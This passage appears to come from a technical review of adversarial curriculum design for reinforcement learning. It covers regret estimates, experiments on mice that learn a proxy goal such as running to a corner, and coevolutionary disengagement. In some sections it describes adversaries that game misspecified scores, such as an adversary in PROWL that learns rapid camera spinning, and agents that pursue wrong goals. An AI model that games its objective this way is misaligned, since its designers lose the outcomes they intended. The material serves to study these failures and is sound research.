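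Small edits could be a disadvantage for the cheese-seeking mouse. If an edit moves the cheese one square from the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner will probably still come across it. The edited maze would then have low regret and might not stay in the buffer long enough for later edits to move the cheese further. A single edit that can put the cheese anywhere avoids this problem.

### Four scores on three levels

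Level replay and ACCEL need a score they can compute from the agent's attempts. The two most common scores use the critic's estimates of future reward. Let V(oₜ) be the estimate at step t of an episode with T steps.

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, replaces the best achievable return with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever obtained in the level:

MaxMC = average over t of (R_max − V(oₜ))

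Positive value loss, or PVL, measures how far attempts turn out better than the critic predicted. The surprise at step t is the reward received plus the discounted new estimate, minus the old estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

PVL = average over t of max(0, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count.

Learnability is simpler. If the agent solves a level in a fraction p of its attempts, the score is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues explain it as the chance of a useful success, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p.

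Suppose there are three solvable mazes in which the cheese gives a reward of 1 and delay doesn't reduce the reward (γ = 1). Suppose also that λ = 1 and that the critic is accurate, with an estimate that stays at p throughout each episode. The surprises from any step to the end then add up to the return minus p. In the maze the agent solves half the time, a success contributes 0.5 to PVL and a failure contributes 0, because negative sums count as 0 in PVL, so the average is 0.25.

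| Score | Mastered (p = 1) | Solved half the time (p = 0.5) | Never yet solved (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PAIRED, antagonist always succeeds | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PAIRED, antagonist no better than the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PVL | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The never-solved maze has the most regret, but only PAIRED scores it above zero, and only if its antagonist is capable. Learnability scores it zero by design, because an agent that never succeeds gets little to learn from. Coevolution researchers had a related idea called reduced virulence, which is discussed under disengagement. MaxMC's zero is a sampling error. R_max is zero because the agent has never earned any reward in that maze, and its record would be exactly the same if the cheese were walled off.

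A single lucky attempt can sharply change a maze's MaxMC score. Suppose a mouse that runs to the corner finds the cheese by chance once in a hundred attempts. Its true regret in that maze is 0.99. After ten attempts, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that it has never succeeded and the maze's MaxMC score is zero. After one success, R_max is 1, the score rises to about 0.99, and the maze goes to the top of the buffer.

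An inaccurate critic makes this worse. If the cheese has nearly always been in the corner, the mouse's critic may be as insensitive to the cheese as CoinRun's was to the coin, and predict 0.9 in every maze. A maze with the cheese elsewhere that the mouse has never solved then gets a MaxMC score of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which is lower than the score of a mastered maze. PVL gives it zero, because the mouse always does worse than predicted. An overconfident critic could therefore push the most informative mazes to the bottom of the ranking, though this follows from the formulas and is not an experimental result.

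### How well the scores track regret

Direct comparisons of the scores with true regret are hard to find. Researchers mostly compare the scores with success rates. For solvable levels where nearly all the reward comes from reaching the goal, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a good estimate of regret should fall as p rises.

Rutherford and colleagues tested this in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot with a laser range sensor drives to a goal past obstacles. They took the best agent from their MaxMC replay runs and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent again on every level and compared the scores with its success rate. MaxMC rose slightly with success, which is the wrong direction for an estimate of regret, and showed no correlation with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but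 was so noisy that it also gave high scores to solved levels. They suspect the cause is the critic, which has trouble estimating value when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

This comparison used one trained agent in one environment, but the contents of the level buffers support the same conclusion. Agents succeeded in 84% to 85% of attempts at levels stored by prioritized level replay and 94% to 97% of attempts at levels stored by ACCEL, averaged over training and three runs. The average learnability of the stored levels was 0.01 or 0.02. A different set of agents had a 69% success rate on randomly sampled levels, even though some of those levels were impossible.

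Rutherford and colleagues also tried an idealised score, 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, on levels they had checked were solvable. It performed about as well as learnability, and both outperformed the usual regret estimates on the agent's worst levels. This suggests that the estimates were at fault, not maximising regret itself. The same score performed poorly when impossible levels were left in, because they have a success rate of zero and so receive the maximum score.

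Sampling for Learnability periodically tests the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The selected levels had an average success rate of 59%. The method needs many extra attempts, and its developers restrict it to deterministic tasks that the agent either solves or fails.

Mead and colleagues instead use a score called maximised negative advantage (MNA), which is high when attempts go worse than the critic predicted. Suppose a mouse turns a corner and sees the cheese, and its critic's estimate rises to 0.9, but the mouse then wanders off and the estimate falls to 0.2. If the critic is right, the mouse could have got a return of 0.9 and has lost 0.7 of it. MNA averages such gaps over the steps of an episode, weighting shorter and longer stretches much as PVL does. With an accurate critic, MNA gives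 the same values as PVL for the three mazes in the table. When the critic is wrong, PVL is high where the critic is too pessimistic, and MNA is high where it is too optimistic.

An optimistic critic would also give high scores to impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This rule reintroduces the blind spot. A maze with the cheese elsewhere would have earned a very high MNA score when the mouse was overconfident, but the rule keeps the maze's score at zero until the mouse happens to find the cheese.

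They then compared the agents trained with each score, using eight training runs per method. The choice of score mattered most in the key-and-door mazes and much less in ordinary ones.

| Training method | Solve rate, key-and-door tests | Solve rate, Sokoban tests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 52% | 0% |
| Level replay with PVL | 3% | 13% |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 29% | 36% |
| Level replay with MNA | 84% | 36% |
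| ACCEL with PVL | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 90% | 21% |

With PVL or MaxMC, level replay did worse on the key-and-door tests than training without an adversary. MNA corrected this, but it did much worse than MaxMC when used with ACCEL in Sokoban. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better when a large proportion of the solvable levels are difficult. These results measure how useful a score is for training, which is only indirect evidence that it tracks regret.

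Koprulu and colleagues tested seven scores at a much larger scale, with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 traffic scenes and up to two billion simulated steps. Level replay cut training time substantially, and with 1,000 scenes it reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps before domain randomization did. No score was best at every scale. The researchers judged MaxMC the most reliable of the regret estimates, which seems to conflict with the JaxNav result. MaxMC may have been more reliable here because repeated visits to a fixed set of scenes allow R_max to approach the best achievable return. The researchers instead credit its independence from the critic's accuracy, but the formula still subtracts the critic's estimate.

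The researchers compared the scores with success, collision and off-road rates at several stages of training, but again not with true regret. The regret estimates agreed more closely as the training set grew, which the researchers attribute to a better critic. The choice of score also affected which scenes the curriculum favoured. Regret estimates increasingly favoured dense traffic, while learnability favoured scenes with few cars, because one failure among three cars changes the success rate more than one among thirty. An adversary can therefore change how often a feature appears in training without anyone deciding that the feature matters.

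### When the adversary games its score

An adversary that maximises estimated regret can succeed by finding real weaknesses in the agent or errors in the estimate. Suppose one maze has a true regret of 0.5 and an estimated regret of 0.4, while another has a true regret of 0.05 and an estimated regret of 0.6. The adversary will choose the second maze. As it searches more levels, the highest-scoring ones become more likely to be levels whose regret is greatly overestimated.

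*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary against a world model, a program that predicts the next frames of a Minecraft video from the player's actions. The adversary controlled the player and earned reward when the predictions were wrong, with a penalty for straying too far from human-like play. The world model trained on a mixture of the clips it had predicted worst and ordinary human recordings.

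With the penalty at its weakest setting, 0.5, the adversary learned to swing the camera around rapidly. Late in training, its camera moved about twice as fast as under the stronger settings. Prediction errors stayed high, but the model's improvement carried over poorly to other situations, and its videos developed visual artefacts. Güzel and colleagues describe this movement as "technically learnable" but say it used up capacity the model needed for more useful cases. With penalties of 1.0 and 1.5, the adversary found more varied failures. At one of these settings, the model's prediction error on failures found by other adversaries was 5.8% lower than after equally long training without an adversary. The researchers ran each setting only once.

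This is reward misspecification in the adversary. Its designers wanted failures that would improve the model when corrected, but they rewarded failures of any kind. In ordinary play, most failures are useful in this way, but those caused by spinning the camera are not. PROWL calls its score "regret", but the score is the total prediction error, including the error that even the best model would make. The penalty left the score unchanged but restricted what the adversary could do to raise it.

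The same thing can happen when the learner is an agent. Mead and colleagues trained their piece-by-piece generator to maximise MaxMC or PVL directly, and the resulting agents were generally worse than those trained with domain randomization, and at best equal to them. One of the seven scores Koprulu and colleagues tested in the driving simulator averages the absolute size of the critic's errors. Penalties for crashing and leaving the road produced large errors, so this score favoured scenes where cars crashed, and it gave the smallest improvement of the seven with 1,000 scenes.

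An adversary can easily game the score when the mouse always runs to the corner. In a cluttered maze with the cheese in the corner, the mouse might always succeed while its critic predicts a return of only 0.8. MaxMC and PVL would then both be 0.2, although the true regret is zero. This maze would rank above one with the cheese elsewhere that the mouse has never solved.

### A score that hides the distinguishing levels

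Success-based scores have the same weakness when an agent ignores the task. Mitsides and colleagues found this problem in a curriculum where a language model writes new levels for a survival game. Agents often collected the game's easy rewards instead of pursuing a level's intended goal. Their success rate was therefore low, and the language model could not distinguish these levels from ones that were too hard. The researchers addressed this by changing the reward, which a later section discusses. Similarly, a mouse that can reach the cheese but always runs to the corner would have a success rate of zero, so the level would have a learnability of zero.

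Suppose a random generator puts the cheese outside the corner in 1% of mazes, and the adversary's score keeps all of these mazes out of the buffer. Domain randomization would train the mouse on them 1% of the time. The original version of level replay would do so about 0.5% of the time if half its training levels are new. Robust level replay trains only on stored levels, so it would never train the mouse on them. Nothing would then penalise running to the corner, and the staleness term would not help, because it applies only to mazes already in the buffer.

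Designers can limit this damage by reserving part of training for levels the adversary did not choose. Mitsides and colleagues devote 20% of each update to the game itself, and Rutherford and colleagues drew half their training levels at random in one of their maze environments. This reserve keeps the distinguishing share above zero but cannot raise it above its natural rate.

In a simulated maze, designers can do better by computing the best achievable return with a shortest-path program and subtracting the mouse's actual average return. This gives the true regret, which is 1 in a maze the mouse could solve but never does, and zero if the cheese is walled off. Replacing only R_max in MaxMC would not be enough, because if the critic predicts 0.9 in the unsolved maze, the score is still only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. True regret is harder to calculate in mazes with several keys and chests, where adversarial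 training ran into trouble that the next section describes.

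## What happened when goal learning was measured

Because researchers can compute the true regret of a mouse in a maze, they can also run a controlled experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small worlds where they could calculate the best achievable return, count the distinguishing levels the adversary chose, and check which goal the agent had learned. They trained agents in each world with and without an adversary.

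### Three worlds and five training methods

Every level is a 13-by-13 grid, and randomly placed walls block about a quarter of the squares. The mouse sees the whole grid and moves one square at a time, for at most 128 steps.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests, using one key for each |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as open chests |
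| Non-distinguishing levels | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing levels | Cheese in a random place | Cheese and dish in separate random places | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Runs per setting | 8 | 3 | 5 |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first earns nothing. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse can visit the corner first and still get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and it can open at most three before it runs out of keys or chests.

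Langosco and colleagues had trained agents in similar mazes with no distinguishing levels. To find out how many an agent needs, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, using 0%, 100% and nine values from 0.001% to 10%.

Domain randomization trained the agent directly on this mixture. Robust level replay and ACCEL drew new levels from the same mixture, but trained the agent only on a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. The researchers ran both adversaries with two estimates of regret. The sample-based estimate is the highest return the agent has obtained in a level minus its current average return there, much like MaxMC without the critic. The exact estimate replaces the highest return obtained with the highest achievable return.

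In the two cheese worlds, finding the best achievable return takes only a shortest-path calculation. In Keys and Chests, the program has to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and three chests. With ten of each, it would have to compare about 2 × 10¹⁷. The exact estimate stands in for a better estimator than current methods offer.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits were deliberately restricted. They could change the walls and the mouse's starting square but not move the cheese or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they could move keys and chests but not change how many there were. ACCEL could therefore make many variations of a distinguishing level that the generator had supplied, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

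All five methods used the same kind of network and the same number of training steps. The adversarial methods also simulated about two extra steps per training step to score levels, which roughly doubled their running time. After training, the researchers measured each agent's average return on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Some of these levels were impossible, so the realistic maximum is the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

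### Separating a wrong goal from poor skills

A low return on the test levels could mean that the mouse pursues the wrong goal or that it is bad at mazes. To tell these apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested each agent on 256 non-distinguishing levels and calculated how much it would have earned on the distinguishing levels if the proxy goal had been rewarded. Training did not use this proxy reward. Both scores are high if the mouse competently runs to the corner and low if it gets lost.

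In the two cheese worlds, agents from every method, at every share, earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels. Agents with a low true return on distinguishing levels had a high proxy return there, so they could find their way through unfamiliar mazes but went to the wrong place.

The check is weaker in Keys and Chests. The proxy goal, "collect keys as well as open chests", does not specify how much a key is worth compared with a chest, so there is no single proxy return to calculate. The researchers instead recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. But a mouse that has trouble finding chests would also accumulate keys, because each level has ten keys and the mouse picks up any key it walks over.

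Low returns in Keys and Chests are less certain evidence of a wrong goal than low returns in the cheese worlds, because they may partly reflect inexperience. In one baseline, agents trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did worse on levels with three keys and ten chests, which the researchers attribute to the agents never having seen such levels. Similarly, an agent that has rarely seen levels with many keys and few chests may do badly on them partly because they are unfamiliar.

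### Training with rare distinguishing levels

With domain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests learned the proxy goal unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to make agents go for the coin, so the required share varies a lot between worlds.

Agents usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels to learn the true goal when an adversary chose their training. At a share of 1% in Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization failed, but both adversaries succeeded with either estimate. Some of these combinations also worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact estimate was the most robust. Its agents pursued the true goal in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with the sample-based estimate was generally the least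 robust of the adversarial methods.

The adversaries' choices explain most of this pattern. They trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, except in Keys and Chests with the sample-based estimate. But the rarer these levels were in the generator's output, the rarer they were in the curriculum, and each method failed once the share was low enough. Among the shares tested, ACCEL with the exact estimate failed only at zero. Theorem 2 allows no such dependence on the training share, so the runs that failed had not come close to a minimax regret policy.

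The training settings give a rough count of the distinguishing levels each agent met. A run of 200 million steps has about 6,100 rounds of training, with 256 levels in each. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization therefore trained the mouse on about 15,600 different distinguishing mazes, and the mouse still learned to run to the corner. ACCEL drew about one batch of new random levels per round, so when 0.001% of levels were distinguishing, the generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing mazes in the whole run. With the exact estimate, that was enough for ACCEL to teach the mouse the intended goal.

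This difference supports the reasoning behind Theorem 1, which concerns the proportion of distinguishing levels rather than their total number. Under domain randomization at 1%, each round contained two or three distinguishing mazes and more than 250 in which running to the corner worked perfectly. ACCEL could fill much of its buffer with variations of the few distinguishing mazes it had found, and keep returning to them as long as the mouse did badly.

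The reported shares are averages over the whole of training, including any period after the mouse had learned to follow the cheese. The adversary may therefore have raised the share much higher than the average while the mouse was still learning.

### Worse than no adversary

In Keys and Chests, agents trained by ACCEL with the sample-based estimate did worse on distinguishing levels than agents trained by domain randomization. The adversary was supposed to correct the agents' goal, but it left them with a goal further from the intended one, or at least less able to pursue the intended goal.

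Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the failure to the way regret is estimated. The estimate for a level can be high only if the agent has done well there at some point. In the cheese worlds, a mouse that has not yet settled into a habit will sometimes find the cheese by accident, and one success is enough to raise the highest return recorded for that maze. In Keys and Chests, a high return requires the mouse to open several chests in reasonable time. If the maze has ten chests, a mouse carrying a key will often run into one. If it has only three, the mouse rarely gets a high return by luck, so the highest recorded return stays low, and so does the estimated regret.

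The following invented figures show how this can reverse the adversary's ranking.

| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Agent's highest return so far | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Agent's current average return | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| True regret | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Sample-based estimate | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The distinguishing level has more than twice the regret of the other one, but the adversary would choose the other one.

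The problem is worse on new levels. When the agent has just tried a level for the first time, its highest return and its average return come from the same few attempts, so the sample-based estimate is zero if those attempts all went equally badly. The estimate therefore partly measures how much the agent's results vary, and they vary very little when the agent consistently does the wrong thing.

This does not explain why ACCEL did worse than level replay, which used the same estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility hurt it by letting biased estimates lead the adversary further astray. A plausible mechanism is that ACCEL edits the levels it replays. If a level ranks highly because its regret is underestimated less than other levels' regret, edited versions of it will probably rank highly for the same reason and crowd out other levels. The replay settings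 also gave the second-ranked level only about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so the curriculum depended heavily on ranking the top level correctly.

It is less clear what happened to the distinguishing share. The researchers report that the adversary did not favour distinguishing levels in these runs, but they do not claim that it pushed the share below the natural rate. If the share had stayed at that rate and nothing else had changed, ACCEL should have done about as well as domain randomization, but it did worse. The adversary may have reduced the share, as expected from the invented figures, or it may have kept the share roughly constant while training the agent on a narrower or less useful set of levels. Reserving some training for random levels would help if the share had fallen, but if the set of levels was too narrow, the adversary would also need to choose more varied ones.

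The evidence that the poor estimate caused the failure is much stronger. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact estimate and changed nothing else, it became robust in Keys and Chests at every positive share they tested. The task, edits and replay settings therefore can't explain the failure without the poor estimate.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose improving on the sample-based estimate by training a separate agent to find the best achievable return or by using a critic's predictions. These methods might have the same weaknesses described earlier for PAIRED's second agent and the critic-based scores.

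Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more capable, they should also become better adversaries, more able to find or construct the rare situations in which an agent pursues the wrong goal. In their experiments, the more flexible adversary did better when it knew the true regret, which supports this argument, but it did worse with the sample-based estimate in Keys and Chests. For the argument to hold, regret estimates would have to improve along with the adversary's ability to search.

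### Edits that can create distinguishing levels

The restriction on ACCEL's edits may have limited what the adversary could do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three other kinds of edit in environments including Cheese in the Corner. Each edited level resulted from twelve small random changes.

In the "constant" version, the last change in each edit placed the cheese again at the natural rates. With a share of 1%, the cheese went to a random square 1% of the time and to the corner 99% of the time, so when ACCEL edited a distinguishing maze, it almost always produced an ordinary one. This version did worse than the one in the main experiments, whose edits left the cheese where it was. Both versions could identify and replay distinguishing mazes, but only the main version could use edits to make more of them.

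The "binomial" version mixed the two approaches. Each of the twelve changes in an edit had a one-in-twelve chance of placing the cheese again, so about 35% of edits left the cheese where it was. Its results fell between those of the other two versions, but in Keys and Chests with the sample-based estimate, it did as badly as the main version.

In the "unrestricted" version, the last edit always moved the cheese to a random square. The adversary could then fill its buffer with distinguishing levels, and agents learned the true goal, even when the generator produced no such levels (a training share of zero). The researchers report that the adversary could fill the buffer using either estimate. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit chose at random between many keys with few chests and few keys with many chests, so about half of all edited levels were distinguishing.

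The result at zero shows that access to distinguishing levels matters a lot, but it is weaker evidence for the value of choosing levels by regret. A designer who can write an edit that moves the cheese to a random square can usually put the same randomness into the level generator, and an agent trained with domain randomization would then also encounter many distinguishing levels. The designer doesn't have to know that the mouse might learn to run to the corner, but does have to let the cheese's position vary. Unrestricted edits offer no protection if nobody thinks to vary the feature that separates the two goals.

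### Longer training, restricted positions and a more conspicuous dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether domain randomization would catch up with the adversarial methods if given more training. In Cheese on a Dish, the world where domain randomization had done best, they trained agents with it for up to 1,500 million steps and agents with adversaries for up to 500 million. At a distinguishing share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that pursued the dish once training went past 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization did not match what most of the adversarial methods had achieved by 200 million.

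This comparison also shows that adversarial methods don't win only because they use more simulation. An adversarial run with 200 million training steps simulates about 600 million steps in total, including those it uses to score levels. Domain randomization had two and a half times as many and still did worse.

Another experiment in Cheese in the Corner kept the cheese within a square region around the corner in the distinguishing training levels, and varied the size of that region. The researchers then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The training shares of the distinguishing levels ranged from 0.03% to 1%, and all the adversaries used the sample-based estimate. Domain randomization produced low returns for every region size. The adversaries raised the share of the distinguishing levels, and in some cases the mouse also learned to follow the cheese outside the region.

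Theorem 2 does not predict this success. For level replay, and for ACCEL when its edits did not move the cheese, no training level had the cheese outside the region, so the adversary could not have chosen the test levels. The mouse must have generalised from cheese near the corner to cheese elsewhere. The result is encouraging but tentative, because the researchers trained three agents per setting at a share of 0.3% and only one at each of the other shares.

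The researchers also varied how prominently the dish appeared in the agent's input. Domain randomization was fairly robust when the dish and the cheese had one input layer each. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the dish six layers to make the proxy goal easier to learn, so part of domain randomization's poor performance in that world reflects the test's design.

The adversarial methods did about equally well with anywhere from one to 24 layers, and the adversary raised the distinguishing share by about the same amount each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra layers affect how the agent responds to a level without making the level's high regret harder for the adversary to detect. This is plausible because regret depends on what the mouse earns, not on why it went to the dish. An adversary that estimates regret well can therefore work against a learning bias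 that nobody has identified.

### Blind spots behind good averages

An agent with a good average return can still fail in a small set of situations. To look for these, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent for each combination of method and share in Cheese in the Corner. They tested each agent in 122 versions of a single maze, with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different place each time. They coloured each square of the maze according to the agent's return when the cheese was there.

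In these heatmaps, the number of cheese positions the mouse reached rose fairly steadily with better adversaries or larger training shares. But some agents that did well overall still failed at certain positions.

Suppose a mouse collects the cheese in 116 of the 122 positions and never in the other six. Its average return falls by only about 5%, which would be hard to see on a graph. But its regret in each of those six mazes is close to 1, so its policy is far from a minimax regret policy. If the cheese were mostly in those six positions during deployment, the mouse would fail most of the time.

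ACCEL's edits may contribute to such gaps. In the main experiments, every variation of a distinguishing maze kept the cheese on the same square. At the lowest training share, a run would have included only about 16 cheese positions outside the corner, however many wall layouts surrounded them, and the mouse would have had to generalise to all the others. But blind spots also appeared with other methods, and no experiment isolated the effect of having few cheese positions.

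The heatmaps record only the true return, so they do not show whether a mouse that misses the cheese in a blind spot has gone to the corner or got stuck elsewhere. They also come from one maze and only the first of the eight runs in each setting.

### How far the results reach

In each of these worlds, the researchers knew the proxy goal in advance. They used this knowledge to count distinguishing levels and choose test levels, but not to estimate regret. In a new environment, a designer might see high returns on every available test without realising that none of them separates the intended goal from the one the agent has learned.

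The reward was also correct in every level, and the agent could see everything it needed. Except in the runs with restricted cheese positions, the distinguishing training levels and the test levels came from the same generator. The experiments mostly changed how common a type of level was, so they offer little evidence about situations unlike any in the level space.

With three to eight runs per setting, the experiments can show what usually happens but would probably miss rare outcomes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze experiment that later inspired Cheese on a Dish. Training left open whether the agents should follow an object's colour or its shape. Changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference, and about one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an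 unusual way. At that rate, eight training runs would have less than a 2% chance of producing one. The study's agents all trained without an adversary, so it does not show whether adversarial training would make such outliers more or less common.

The timing of distinguishing levels might matter as well. When they are very rare, the mouse may have learned to run to the corner long before the adversary finds the first one. Brown and Young found that when two successive training goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change which objects the agent preferred at the end. They changed the reward rather than the levels, but a similar experiment with levels would be easy to run in Cheese in the Corner. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same distinguishing levels, early in training for one group and late for the other, and compare the goals they learn.

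Repeating or extending the work would take little computing power by current standards. Each of the main runs took between 40 and 110 minutes on a single graphics processor, and together they took about 1,200 processor-hours. The open-source library *jaxgmg* provides all three worlds and three others, including a follow-the-leader task and a monster world that are both similar to Shah and colleagues' examples. Its developers describe it as a work in progress, and its built-in training code supports only Cheese in the Corner.

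## Disengagement: when the curriculum stops teaching

In the ACCEL runs in Keys and Chests, the adversary chose unhelpful levels. A curriculum can also reach a point where its levels hardly change the agent. Coevolution researchers call this disengagement and have studied it in a game simple enough to follow step by step.

### Counting ones

In *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 25 binary strings, the hosts and the parasites. Each string had 100 bits, all initially zero. In every generation, each string played five random opponents from the other population. The string with more ones won a point, and a draw gave each side half a point. Strings with more points were more likely to reproduce, and each bit of a copy had a 3% chance of mutating. An observer could measure progress by counting ones, but selection depended only on points.

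Cartlidge and Bullock gave the parasites an advantage. A mutating bit had a 50% chance of becoming a 1 in a host and a 75% chance in a parasite. They argue that such imbalances are common. In Hillis's experiment, for example, it was easier at first to find a list that was hard to sort than a network that was hard to defeat.

In a run presented as typical, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again between 250 and 500. Every parasite had more ones than every host, so all the parasites got full points and all the hosts got none. Because scores within each population were identical, parents were selected at random.

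Mutation continued, and both populations lost much of what they had gained. Suppose a fraction q of the bits are ones, and a mutating bit becomes a one with probability B. Without selection, one generation changes the expected fraction to q + 0.03(B − q), so the distance from B shrinks by 3%. After 100 generations, about 5% of that distance remains. The hosts therefore drifted towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75. The populations were then so far apart that it took a rare, large mutation to bring them back into contact.

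When Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge used a similar game with a larger imbalance, one population drifted to about 25 ones and the other to about 75, too far apart to meet again by chance.

An agent trained by gradients does not undergo random mutation, so it need not lose its skills this way. But many training methods add a small bonus for varied actions, which could gradually erode what the agent has learned if there is no reward to counteract it. This is an inference from the form of the training objective, not an experimental result.

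### Reduced virulence

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, favours parasites that sometimes lose. They took the idea from biology, where a parasite that harms its host too much may not survive long enough to reproduce. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the highest score of any parasite in that generation. Its fitness is

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. The formula can also be written as 1 − (1 − x/λ)², which shows that fitness peaks at x = λ. At λ = 1, winning more always increases fitness. At λ = 0.75, the fittest parasites win three quarters as often as the most successful one. At λ = 0.5, the formula becomes

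f(x, 0.5) = 4x − 4x² = 4x(1 − x)

This has the same shape as learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Reduced virulence uses the parasite's success rate instead, but swapping success for failure leaves p(1 − p) unchanged.

| Parasite's relative score x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness at λ = 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Fitness at λ = 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
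| Fitness at λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Learnability if the agent fails a fraction x of attempts | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |

The match is algebraic and does not show that one idea inspired the other, but both formulas favour tests with mixed results. Monette and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is the variance of an agent's return when the agent can only solve or fail a level. Cartlidge and Bullock similarly explain that reduced virulence selects parasites that produce a range of scores among the hosts.

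Reduced virulence and learnability differ when even the best parasite often loses. If it wins 60% of its contests, reduced virulence with λ = 0.5 gives the highest fitness to parasites that win 30%, whereas learnability always peaks at 50%. Reduced virulence cannot restart a contest in which every parasite beats every host, because scaling gives them all x = 1 and so equal fitness, whatever the value of λ. Similarly, all levels have equal learnability when the agent fails every one.

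Cartlidge and Bullock repeated their run with the same random seed but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, which prevented the long disengagement. When they used λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both kept a high number of ones. However, with lower virulence the populations tended to settle into a close contest well short of the best possible strings, because the parasites were under less selection pressure to become difficult opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock concluded that λ should change during a run, but they had no successful way to adjust it automatically.

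Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared two later methods that adjust to how the contest is going. Adaptive virulence changes the virulence to keep a population's average score near a target. Substitution of the fittest holds back the leading population by replacing some of its best members with its worst, and helps the trailing population by replacing some of its worst members with its best. They ran each method 50 times for every combination of mutation biases. Substitution kept the populations engaged in all 50 runs for 38 combinations, compared with 12 for adaptive virulence. Yet the two methods found a perfect host about equally often, partly because adaptive virulence sometimes lost engagement only after finding one. A curriculum that is better at keeping populations engaged therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better learner.

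### Adversaries that minimise return

In environment design, the closest equivalent of a maximally virulent parasite is an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent gets the lowest return. The corresponding training objective is to maximize the agent's return in its worst level.

This objective fails if the level space includes a maze with the cheese walled off. Every policy earns zero there, so no policy can have a worst-case return above zero. A mouse that stands still is therefore optimal, and so is one that always runs to the corner.

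Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version in Theorem 4. Let w be the best achievable return in the least rewarding level. A policy can be optimal for the worst-case objective while earning only w in other levels, or the lowest possible return above w where w itself is not possible. If w is 0.3 and the best return in deployment is 0.95, the policy can fall 0.65 short of the best return. Theorem 2 rules out this loss for a policy that exactly minimises its worst-case regret, provided the agent can see the level.

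To test such adversaries, the researchers replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's current return in level replay and two versions of ACCEL. They trained agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. The adversaries quickly filled their buffers with levels where the agent earned nothing. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, averaged over training. About 18% of the mazes from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner are unsolvable.

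The unsolvable share fell to about 50% as distinguishing levels became more common. The paper's text gives this figure for a distinguishing share of zero, but the trend it describes implies that the distinguishing share was 100%.

The agents did badly on both distinguishing levels and ordinary ones, including mazes with the cheese in the corner. This is a capability failure by the test that Langosco and colleagues used to separate wrong goals from missing skills, because a mouse that cannot reliably reach the corner is not competently pursuing that goal. Theorem 4 permits a skilful agent with the wrong goal, but the agents in this experiment had few skills of any kind.

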